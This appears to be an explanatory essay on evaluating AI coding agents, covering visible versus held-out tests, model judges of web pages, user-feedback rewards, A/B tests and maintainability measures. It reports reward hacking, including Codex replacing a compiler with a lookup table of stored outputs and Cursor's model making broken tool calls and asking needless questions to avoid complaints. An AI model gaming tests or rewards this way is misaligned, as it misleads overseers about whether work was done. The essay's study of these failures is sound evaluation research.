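Agents porting a program can translate the old source code line by line, while agents building one from scratch have only its specification and tests. In early 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. The compiler is 186,000 lines of Rust. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents worked under continuous human supervision and developed the compiler against the "torture" tests of GCC, a long-established C compiler. That suite has more than 900 programs, and the agents' compiler passes them all.

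Zhao and colleagues then ran Anthropic's compiler on the C compiler tests from their own benchmark. It passed 97.8 per cent of 46 tests of single language features, but only 83.3 per cent of a second set of 299. Almost all the failures arose because the torture tests check that valid programs produce the right output but never check that the compiler rejects invalid ones. For example, Anthropic's compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and a `break` statement outside any loop, both of which GCC rejects.

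The 83.3 per cent makes this weakness look smaller than it is, because 150 of the 299 tests came from the torture suite, which wasn't held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, as its developers' results imply, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66 per cent. It passed more than 97 per cent of the 88 tests that combined features in valid programs, so it must have wrongly accepted about four-fifths of the other 61, which were invalid programs.

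This matters because programmers rely on the compiler to point out mistakes. Differential testing could have revealed the gap by deleting a bracket from a valid program, or adding an argument, and checking whether GCC still accepts it. It wouldn't have measured how fast the compiled programs run or how easy the compiler's source code is to maintain. To improve speed, an agent would need an evaluator that also times the compiled programs against GCC's.

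### Visible tests and held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, on 30 programming tasks, measures how far a visible test score overstates the quality of a new program. The programs range from a reader for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel at about 110,000. Those lengths are for reference programs that pass all the tests. Each agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real users would. The gap is

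visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The visible tests for a database, for example, check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might combine these features by joining a table of employees to a table of departments, grouping the result by department and keeping only some of the groups. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but 35 per cent of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

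This was the most common type of failure. Deliberate exploits were rare but sometimes extreme. On the C compiler task, OpenAI's agent Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

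The same search had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search kept the table because the table scored higher than the compiler. An evaluator that generated new C programs for each attempt and compared the results with GCC's would have scored the table near zero. The agent could still have cheated by having its compiler call GCC, so the evaluator would also have to remove GCC from the machine where that compiler runs.

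Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. This is too broad, because someone who honestly builds each feature but makes mistakes in combining them will have a gap too. A small gap also doesn't mean a program is good. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and the real compiler's 10-point gap was much smaller than the database's, although both passed well under half of the held-out tests. The held-out score is a better basis for choosing between programs.

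### Program size, model and search method

The gap grows with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Individual runs vary widely around this trend (R² = 0.21), so size alone is a poor predictor of the gap for a particular program.

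Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of connections between features, which increases much faster than the number of tests for single features. The benchmark strengthens this effect because its larger programs come with hardly any more visible tests than its smaller ones.

| Program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench, under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
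| SpecBench, 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| SpecBench, over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |
| Bun, before the port | 535,496 | 60,624 | 113 |

A test in one project may check much more than a test in another, so the last column is only a rough comparison. But the Bun agents had about a hundred times as many tests per line as the agents on the largest SpecBench tasks, and they also had the original source code and a far larger budget. A SpecBench run cost $19 on average and typically took two to four hours. The SpecBench results therefore suggest what to expect when someone asks for a large new program and supplies fifty tests. They don't mean that half of a large port will fail.

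Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest had some gap. Nearly all the models reached almost the same visible score, so the visible tests couldn't distinguish them, while the weaker ones scored much lower on the held-out tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a fairly strong model at the time, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points.

The search method made less difference, and no method was best for every agent. The team compared three:

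- *Linear* search always continues from the latest version.
- *Autoresearch*, named after Karpathy's program, also works in a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- *AIDE* explores several branches and expands the one that scores highest.

With Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out score and autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent that the team ran with several other models, AIDE had the largest gap. Claude Code did about equally badly with all three.

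Longer searches didn't close the gap, and the worst cases often grew worse. The team had seen a similar pattern in an earlier study of GPU kernels, where the visible score was a kernel's speed on its own and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

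Adding tests that combine features had mixed results. It cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more tests help an agent that can build the combined features but had no reason to. If the agent can't build them, it may satisfy the new tests with further special cases. The evaluator should still keep some tests hidden, since otherwise nobody would notice whether the agent had built the features or only added special cases.

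### Using another agent as the evaluator

Some long tasks have neither an old program to copy nor a complete test suite. The specification may leave most decisions open, such as how to name the files or divide the work between them, so a test written in advance could reject a good program. For such tasks, the Qwen Team in *The Verification Horizon* had a second agent evaluate the code. This agent reads the finished code, decides what to check against the specification and continues over several rounds, so its checks can fit the program the first agent wrote.

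The team used the filter's verdicts to choose examples for training a model. These examples consistently gave better results than a random selection of the same size. This is useful, but it is a weak test of the filter's accuracy, because a filter can beat random selection while misclassifying many individual programs. Its errors add some bad examples to the training data and discard some good ones, which matters little if the chosen examples are better on average.

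A search would depend much more on the evaluator, because it would keep whichever program the evaluator rated highest. The Qwen Team calls its evaluator approximate. Sumner's reviewing agents had an easier job because they could check each Rust file against the Zig original, but he still relied on the test suite to decide when the port was ready to merge.

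## Web pages judged by rubrics, simulated clicks and users

Sumner's agents could compare their port with the old version of Bun, but an agent asked for a new web page usually has only a short request to work from. Its code may run without errors and still produce a page where the text overlaps or the "Buy" button does nothing. An evaluator therefore has to check how the page looks and how it responds.

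People disagree more about how a page looks than about whether its buttons work. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers each chose the design they preferred in 600 pairs of screens. On average, two designers made the same choice 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They agreed on 72 per cent of forms but only 54 to 57 per cent of login screens.

This disagreement limits how closely any evaluator can match individual designers. Suppose each pair has a consensus favourite, which each designer independently picks with probability q. Two designers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.624 when q is about 0.75. Even an evaluator that always picked the consensus favourite would then disagree with an individual designer on about one pair in four.

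### Scoring a page against a checklist

*The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's simplest evaluator for web pages, a *rubric judge*. This is a language model that reads a page's source code and screenshots, then scores the page from 0 to 10 on each item of a checklist. The team tested it on 671 tasks, using pages made by eight models and an average of 25.9 checklist items per task. About 38 per cent of the items covered whether features worked, and 26 per cent covered visual style or layout.

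The team compared the results with human ratings in two ways. They averaged over all the tasks to check whether the judge ranked the eight models in the same order as the human ratings, and they also looked at 15,698 individual comparisons.

| Judge model | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs of models in the right order | Agreement on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40% to 41% |
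| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 34% to 36% |

(The third column follows from a second rank correlation that the team reported, Kendall's tau, if no models tied.)

Agreement below 50 per cent may still be better than guessing, because ties probably count as a third possible result. Including ties can lower agreement considerably. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts comparing pairs of web pages agreed on 65.0 per cent of them with ties included and 91.3 per cent without.

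A judge can also rank models well while being unreliable on single pages, because its errors average out over many tasks. Suppose one model's page is better than another's on every task, and the judge picks the better page 55 per cent of the time, with independent errors. On one task this is hardly better than a coin toss, but over 671 tasks the judge has a more than 99 per cent chance of picking the better model's page more often than the other's. Averaging does not help if the judge consistently favours one model's style.

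A search can't rely on this averaging because it has to choose between two attempts at the same page. Two attempts by one model are also likely to be closer in quality than pages by two different models, which makes the choice harder. The rank correlation doesn't show which judge would choose better, since Qwen3.6-Max ranked the models slightly more accurately but agreed less often on individual comparisons. A judge meant for a search is therefore best tested on pairs of attempts at the same task.

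Training falls in between. It combines many verdicts, so random errors partly cancel, but the model can learn to exploit any consistent bias in the judge.

### Clicking through the page

Screenshots show a page only in certain states, and a judge that reads the code has to guess what happens when someone clicks. The Qwen Team therefore built an *interactive judge*, which tests the page in a browser. For a to-do list, it would work roughly like this:

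1. A planning model receives the checklist and a description of the page's controls. It writes the whole list of actions at once: type "milk", press Enter, tick the box, click "Delete".
2. A program carries out the actions in a live browser and records the screen.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

Planning every click at once takes fewer model calls than consulting a model after each one, but the plan can't adapt. If a pop-up covers the tick box, the remaining clicks may miss their targets, and a working page loses marks. When the team repeated a test and gave the planner the checklist it had previously lacked, both models' ratings rose by about 15 points, probably because the earlier clicks had missed some working features.

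The Qwen Team also compared judges as rewards for reinforcement learning. Models trained on static judges, which see only code or fixed screenshots, learned to write ever more code for the page's appearance and behaviour, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team attributes this to the reward coming from the page's behaviour rather than its source code. But the interactive judge also reads the source code, so the comparison doesn't fully establish that explanation.

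*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, using two reward models fitted to people's choices between websites. One was given only the code, and the other only recordings of a program clicking on the site at random. A model trained with the recording-based reward wrote 35.7 per cent less code than one trained with the code-only reward, at comparable quality, and 88.5 per cent of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3 per cent for the code-only model. Removing the code from the judge's input therefore seems to reduce the incentive to write more of it.

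The Qwen Team also used its interactive judge to select training examples. The model attempted each task four times, and the team trained it on the attempts the judge selected. Its score on a benchmark with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. On an automated benchmark, its rating rose from 1509 to 1545, equivalent to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons with the earlier version. The human result is better evidence, because the automated benchmark uses the same kind of judge that selected the training examples. The automated benchmark's ratings are also noisy. When the team scored the same recordings five times, one model's rating varied by 26 points.

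### How often model judges agree with people

Chi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the model-ranking company Arena, also measured how often models agreed with real users' votes on 6,858 pairs of websites, excluding ties. The users had requested the sites and tried both versions before voting for one. Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6 per cent of the votes when given only code, 67.6 per cent when also given a screenshot, and 69.1 per cent when also given a recording of an agent using the site. Neither addition significantly improved GPT 5.6 Luna's agreement with the votes.

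Interaction helped judges more with the factual question of whether a particular feature worked. The team took broken features from users' complaints about games that agents had built for them. Judges recognised 71.1 per cent of these when they could play the game and 63.0 per cent from the code alone. They recognised slightly more than 90 per cent of working features either way. Even judges who could play the game therefore missed 29 per cent of the broken features and, as with unit tests, false accepts at that rate would ruin a search in which correct attempts are rare.

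It can still be useful for repairs. An agent that played the game to check its work fixed 75.5 per cent of the broken features within five attempts, compared with 55.4 per cent for an agent that checked only the code. A stronger model decided which repairs had succeeded, so its errors affect both figures.

*WebDevJudge* tested models from 2025 as judges on 654 pairs of web pages, including ties. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the expert labels on 70.3 per cent of pairs, while human evaluators did so on 84.6 per cent. Agreement was on average over 8 points higher when models compared two pages directly than when they scored each page separately.

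*Position bias* means that the order of the pages affects the verdict. When the team swapped the order, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on about one pair in six, and in nearly all of these cases it favoured whichever page came second. Chi and colleagues avoid this by judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Model judges can also read a requirement too literally. One checklist required a row of stars for rating "Demonstration", and the page had the same row labelled "Presentation". Evaluators were supposed to accept equivalent features, but the model judges rejected this one while the human accepted it.

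Reading a page's code and clicking through the page also produce different errors. In 502 checks of whether a page could perform a task, GPT-4.1 read the code and approved 90.0 per cent of the feasible tasks, but 28 per cent of its approvals were wrong. An agent using a browser approved only 70.3 per cent of the feasible tasks, because it sometimes failed to operate a page that worked, but 18 per cent of its approvals were wrong. Combining the two methods raised agreement on whole pages by only slightly more than a point.

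Some judges approve changes too readily. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 43 per cent when it judged proposed improvements to interfaces. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its agreement with the majority of human evaluators from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, below the average agreement of 0.724 between human experts.

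### Fitting a score to an expert's choices

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users against using a language model with a rubric as the live score, because it is slow, noisy and quickly exploited. It recommends instead a formula fitted to an expert's choices between pairs. In a small case, this formula can be worked out by hand.

Suppose a program can measure two things about a page: the number of fonts and the number of places where text overlaps. Let the score be

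S = −u × fonts − v × overlaps,

where u and v are weights to be found. Logistic regression assumes that the expert chooses page A over page B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(S_B − S_A)).

The expert now judges 60 pairs.

| Page A compared with page B | Expert chose A |
|---|---|
| One font fewer | 15 of 20 times |
| One overlap fewer | 18 of 20 times |
| One font fewer, but one overlap more | 5 of 20 times |

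In the first row the odds are 15 to 5, so u is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. In the second they are 18 to 2, so v is the logarithm of 9, or 2.20. One overlap therefore counts as much as two extra fonts. With these weights, A scores 1.10 lower than B in the third row, so the expert should choose A a quarter of the time, which matches the data exactly. Real choices wouldn't fit exactly, and the regression would find the weights that make them most probable.

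A page with three fonts and no overlaps scores −3.3, and one with two fonts and one overlap scores −4.4. The evaluator would keep the first page, and these scores would be the same on every run. But the weights are uncertain. With 60 choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval for u runs from about 0.2 to 2.0, so the formula may give an overlap the wrong weight relative to a font.

The formula also has an obvious exploit, which is to submit a blank page. It has no fonts and no overlaps, so it scores 0, the highest possible score. The expert never compared a blank page with a real one because no designer would submit one, but a search could produce one. A check that the page contains the requested content would reject it. To catch less obvious exploits, the expert can compare the search's top-scoring pages with ordinary ones, and the engineer can then refit the formula, adding new measurements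 where needed.

A neural network can replace the two hand-picked measurements. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) trains one on designers' choices between screenshots and on pairs made from their comments and edits. Chi and colleagues' reward models use the same formula for the probability of a choice, but a network computes S. The model given both code and recordings was trained on 20,160 earlier votes and agreed with about 70 per cent of the new ones, slightly more than their best general-purpose judge.

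Those experiments also show a limit to Google's advice. The code-only reward model was a fixed function fitted to human choices, yet training on it produced much longer code than training on recordings did. A fixed function gives repeatable scores with little compute, but a model can still exploit whatever the function wrongly rewards, so the choice of measurements matters as much as the fit to human choices.

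### What users' replies reveal

Users can judge the work they asked for without a rubric, but they rarely give it a score. The Qwen Team looked for judgments in the messages that senior engineers at its company sent to a coding assistant during their daily work, which was not limited to web pages. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds from 125,528 conversations, each round being one user message and the assistant's response. Excluding opening requests, it classed 76.6 per cent of the user messages as neutral about the previous response, 20.0 per cent as negative and 3.5 per cent as positive.

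In most neutral messages, the user moves on to the next request. Often this means the work was acceptable, since people tend to speak up when something is broken. But a user may also move on without testing the code, or after fixing it without saying so. Some messages are neutral only because the team told the labelling model to label unclear cases that way. The last response in each conversation gets no reply, and these make up 23 per cent of all responses. A lack of complaint is also not evidence that the code is secure or will still be in use months later.

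Explicit approval can be ambiguous too. One message labelled positive, "do it", approved the assistant's plan before there was any result to judge. Complaints are more informative. The labelling model was highly confident about 81.8 per cent of the negative messages, compared with 18.7 per cent of the neutral ones. It attributed 56.6 per cent of the complaints to errors in carrying out the work and 21.1 per cent to misunderstanding the request.

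The team then trained models on these conversations. The baseline learned to imitate every response equally. Span-KTO made approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and imitated only the neutral ones. It beat the baseline on all five coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified the score rose from 54.2 to 59.8 per cent, and on an internal software engineering benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent. These results suggest that complaints contain useful information about correctness, but they don't show that users were more satisfied or that web pages improved.

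Discarding the rejected responses lowered the model's average score on three bug-fixing benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, whereas giving them 80 per cent of the normal weight raised it to 44.4. A user may reject a response because of one mistake, even though most of the work in it is worth learning from.

The Qwen Team used stored conversations, so the model couldn't influence the replies during training. Cursor trains its Composer model on reactions from current users and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages. Cursor says the signal is noisy and that training on it requires large batches to make progress.

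According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, the model also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work, by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing the code. Users can't reject an edit the agent never makes, so a reward based on complaints also needs a penalty for leaving the request unfinished.

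## Product and maintenance outcomes that arrive after release

Cursor can see within hours whether users keep an agent's edit, but it takes months to learn whether customers renew their subscriptions or whether other programmers can build on the code. An agent could make thousands more attempts in those months, so its search needs an earlier measurement that predicts these outcomes.

### What an A/B test costs

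Companies usually measure the effect of a change to a website with an *A/B test*. The test randomly assigns some users to the current version (A) and others to the changed version (B), then compares a metric such as revenue per user. Since the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a house-search box on a Microsoft site. The best design raised revenue per user by almost 10 per cent. Guessing the winner is hard, and only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they targeted.

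An A/B test would be a good evaluator for an agent in one respect, because it observes real users instead of a model of them. But small improvements take a long time to detect. Suppose 4 per cent of a shop's visitors buy something, and a change raises that share by 0.5 per cent, to 4.02 per cent. The formula for repeated training runs also works for visitors. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean is (1 − p)/p, which is 24 here, so each version needs about

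15.7 × 24 / 0.005² ≈ 15 million

visitors. A shop with 2 million new visitors a week would need 15 weeks to test one change. An improvement ten times as large needs a hundredth of the visitors, or about a day's traffic, though Kohavi and colleagues treat a week as the minimum because behaviour varies with the day of the week.

Large platforms run many tests at once by placing each user in several unrelated ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. An agent could use only a fraction of that capacity, because candidates that change the same part of a page have to split the same visitors between them. AlphaDev, by comparison, examined up to 12 million programs on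 a single task. The data from each test must also be processed. According to Bing (2013), a two-week test with 10 per cent of its users in each group produced about 4 terabytes.

Ending tests early would save time, but the search would then select candidates that scored well by chance. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67 per cent chance of falling outside the 95 per cent range for a 21-day test.

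The evaluator can also measure an outcome incorrectly. When Bing added code that slightly slowed the response to a click, recorded clicks rose even though users weren't clicking more. Several browsers cancel the message that reports a click if the user leaves the page too quickly, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. An agent rewarded for clicks could therefore raise its score by slowing the site.

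Karpathy's requirement that attempts be resettable is also hard to meet, because users remember what happened to them. Three months after a bug gave one group of Bing users a very bad experience, their behaviour had still not fully recovered. Any later test that reused the group would have been biased from the start. Bing therefore draws new random groups for each test, which spreads the affected users across both versions.

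### Worse search results, higher revenue

Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. When a bug in an experiment showed some users very poor search results, Kohavi and colleagues report, distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. People who couldn't find an answer searched again, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts had become more useful relative to the results. An agent optimising either metric would have been rewarded for making the search engine worse.

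To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries per month into three factors:

users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of use that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users, so that number can't be part of the score. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a fall may mean that people found the answer sooner or gave up. Sessions per user rises when satisfied people come back, and Bing made it a key component of the measure it uses to judge experiments.

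For example, someone who has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each makes 20 queries in total. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If frustration later reduces sessions to 8, the total falls to 17.6, but a short test may end before that happens. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment in which Bing deliberately degraded its results. Users put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often.

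A bug of this kind is less likely to improve the new metric, sessions per user, but the metric is also harder to measure precisely. For most metrics, a longer test gives a more precise result because more users enter it. With sessions per user, the differences between frequent and occasional users also grow with time, and over 31 days this almost exactly cancelled the benefit of the extra users. Bing therefore has to put more users into each test from the start, so it can run fewer tests.

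### Predicting a later outcome from an early one

Sessions per user still covers only a few weeks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which an early measurement can replace a later outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the condition formally: among users with the same background and the same early measurements, knowing which version they received must not help predict the later outcome. Susan Athey and colleagues built on this with the *surrogate index*, which uses historical data to predict the later outcome from several early measurements and then compares the average predictions for the two versions.

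In the made-up example below, the early measurement is how many days a user was active in the first week, and the later outcome is whether the user is still active after six months.

| First week | Past users still active after six months | Share of users, old version | Share of users, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on five or more days | 80% | 50% | 55% |
| Active on fewer days | 40% | 50% | 45% |

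The index for the old version is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent. For the new version it is 0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 40 = 62 per cent. After one week, the company would therefore predict a gain of 2 percentage points at six months.

This prediction depends on three assumptions. Random assignment satisfies the first, that the two groups were alike before the test. The other two can fail even in a perfectly run experiment.

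Prentice's condition fails if the new version affects the later outcome in a way that the early measurement doesn't capture. Suppose the new version increases visits by showing people sensational headlines, and they later tire of them. If only 70 per cent of its most active users stay, its true retention is 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 40 = 56.5 per cent. The change lowered retention, although the index predicted an improvement. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

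The condition also fails if something unmeasured affects both early and later behaviour. People with a lot of free time may be active in the first week and six months later. A reminder that brings others back for a fifth day doesn't give them more free time. If they still leave at the old rate, the true gain is zero instead of 2 points. Randomising the versions doesn't remove this problem, because nobody randomised how active people were. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such hidden causes leads the index to overestimate the long-term effect.

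The remaining assumption, *comparability*, is that the 80 and 40 per cent figures from past users also hold for the users in the test. They may not if the product or its users have changed.

To check a surrogate index, a company has to continue some experiments until the later outcome arrives. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used 14 days of data on a metric to predict a product change's effect on it at 63 days, and the statistical conclusions matched those from the 63-day results in about 95 per cent of cases. But the index identified only 79 per cent of the changes that deserved a launch on the 63-day results in one analysis, and 65 per cent in another. Overall agreement was probably high because most changes had no clear effect at either date. In a search, the missed changes are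 false rejects, which usually do little harm.

An index can also give better results than an early measurement of the outcome itself. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of choosing which customers should receive an intervention. With only the first month of data, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Policies that directly optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index and the long-term outcome had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

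### Learning proxies from past experiments

Historical data on individual users can't show whether early activity causes later activity or whether the same users tend to do both. A company with many long experiments can instead check whether the changes that raised an early metric also raised the later outcome. The workshop participants broadly preferred this approach, but few companies have enough long experiments, since a proxy that combines ten metrics needs at least ten experiments.

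Chance can also produce a false relationship between early and later effects. Suppose the new version has no effect in any of 100 experiments. In some of them, the new version's group happens to include more heavy users, so it is more active both after a week and after six months. A regression across the experiments would show early gains predicting later ones. One solution is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves, then use the early effect in one half to predict the later effect in the other. The chance imbalances in the two halves are independent, so they no longer create a link.

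Experiments that a company has continued for months are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test that is going very badly. This leaves less evidence on how proxies behave for harmful changes. A proxy that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to the order of search results, so Sigerson and colleagues recommend using it only for changes of the same kind.

Optimising a proxy can break its correlation with the outcome it stands in for. One participant gave the example of a metric that counts whether users return after seven days, which had tracked activity at 60 days in past experiments. A team could raise it by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, and an agent with access to the notification schedule might well do the same.

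For ordinary changes, the early and late effects usually have the same sign. Sigerson and colleagues say that the published literature probably overstates reversals because they make better stories, but that systematic evidence is scarce. Most of the reversals the participants knew of came from changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to get game players to pay, and some pricing tests.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
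|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking, including those against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher watch time than the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

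People proposed the changes behind this evidence. An agent strongly optimised to raise a week's activity would probably find more changes like the one in the first row, because lowering quality is an easy way to raise that score. Cursor's Composer, which learns from live users, had already found ways to avoid their complaints without doing better work.

An effect can keep the same sign but change in size enough to alter a decision. At Pinterest, a notification badge at first raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent, but the gain later fell to 2.5 per cent. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Anyone running a search would also need to know how such changes affect the ranking of candidates, because if every effect faded by the same proportion, the candidate that did best after a week would still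 be the best choice.

### The cost of edits nobody has requested

With code, the delay is longer, and it is less clear what to measure. A team that keeps a program for years has to keep changing it, and code is *maintainable* if those changes take little work. Maintainability is hard to score partly because nobody has requested most of those changes yet.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches source code. The first request covers only Python files. An agent could write the rules for Python directly into the search function or put each language's rules in a separate module. Both versions pass the same tests. The next request adds JavaScript and C++, and a later one adds Go, Rust and Java. The first design needs rewriting each time, while the second needs only new modules. If those requests had never come, the simpler first design might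 have been the better choice.

Existing rewards rarely capture outcomes that arrive after release. Masud and colleagues classify resolving issues, locating bugs and repairing programs as maintenance tasks. The systems they survey mostly base rewards for these tasks on test results, similarity to a known answer or a learned preference, all of which are available on the day of the edit. The maintainers in METR's study could judge whether a patch looked easy to change later, but they couldn't observe whether it was.

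### What static measures predict

A program can calculate a *static measure* from source code without running that code. The best-known is *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through a function. It equals one plus the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader measure called CodeHealth, which scores each file from 1 to 10 and deducts points for more than 25 kinds of *code smell*, patterns that tend to make code harder to understand. Earlier studies linked low scores to higher maintenance costs, more defects and slower progress by new team members. CodeHealth outperformed two competitors, including Microsoft's Maintainability Index, on a maintainability benchmark. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, and took part in those studies, so independent replication would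 be useful.

These are correlations across ordinary code, which people didn't write to maximise the score. Orlanski and colleagues' own measure shows how an agent could exploit the difference. They give each function a weight,

complexity × √(lines of code),

and define *erosion* as the share of the total weight in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, which weighs 72, and two with a complexity of 4 and 9 lines, which weigh 12 each. Its erosion is 72/96, or 75 per cent. If the agent cuts the large function into two halves with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls to zero. That may make the code clearer, or it may leave two functions that nobody can understand separately. The agents in their study never saw this score, so they had no reason to do this.

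### Asking other developers to extend the code

A more direct test is to ask someone else to change the code. Borg and colleagues did this in a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

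The second group's completion times and code quality did not differ significantly between code whose original developer had used AI and code whose developer had not. The team's analysis suggests that any improvement from AI was small at most and highly uncertain. In the first phase, developers with an assistant had finished faster, with a median reduction in completion time of 30.7 per cent. On this evidence, they saved time without any obvious disadvantage to the next developer.

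The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so a developer still guided each piece of AI-written code. It measured only one round of further work on one application, so it would not have shown problems that build up over many edits. Its method is the closest of any here to the real goal, but recruiting 151 people for each comparison in a search would not be possible.

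### Agents that build on their own code

Orlanski and colleagues automated the later edits in *SlopCodeBench*, which has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, with three to eight stages per problem. An agent writes a program for the first specification. At each later stage it receives a new specification and has to extend its own code, without any record of its earlier reasoning. The agent never sees the tests, and it chooses the internal design because the specifications describe only what the program should do.

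None of the 15 models completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 per cent of the stages. Those tests include the ones from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 per cent of the stages when only each stage's new tests were counted, and 66.8 per cent when only the core functions were tested. Across the models, the pass rate on core functions fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent as the problems progressed, and the average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold. More recent models may do better.

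The code also got worse by both of the benchmark's static measures. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, rose in 75.5 per cent. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and it deteriorated faster. The verbosity comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents, because the team chose the patterns partly from waste it had seen in agents' code.

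Telling the agents to write clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to 34.8 per cent but didn't slow the deterioration. The instructions also raised the cost per stage by 12.1 per cent on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

These figures don't establish that bad structure caused the later failures. Later stages may be harder, and a larger program leaves more room for error even if it is well designed. An experiment could separate these causes by giving agents the same late request, with some starting from a clean version of the program and others from an eroded version.

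That experiment could also become an evaluator. The people who set a task would write several future requests and hide them from the agent. After each attempt, a fixed second agent would carry out the requests on the first agent's code, and the score would combine the second agent's success rate, cost and time. GPT-5.5 averaged $1.51 and six minutes per stage, so five hidden requests would cost about $7.50 and take half an hour, which would be practical for the best candidates in a search. The score would measure how easily one agent can make those particular changes, so a team would still have to check that it predicts the cost of the changes that customers later request.

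### More code, fewer extra releases

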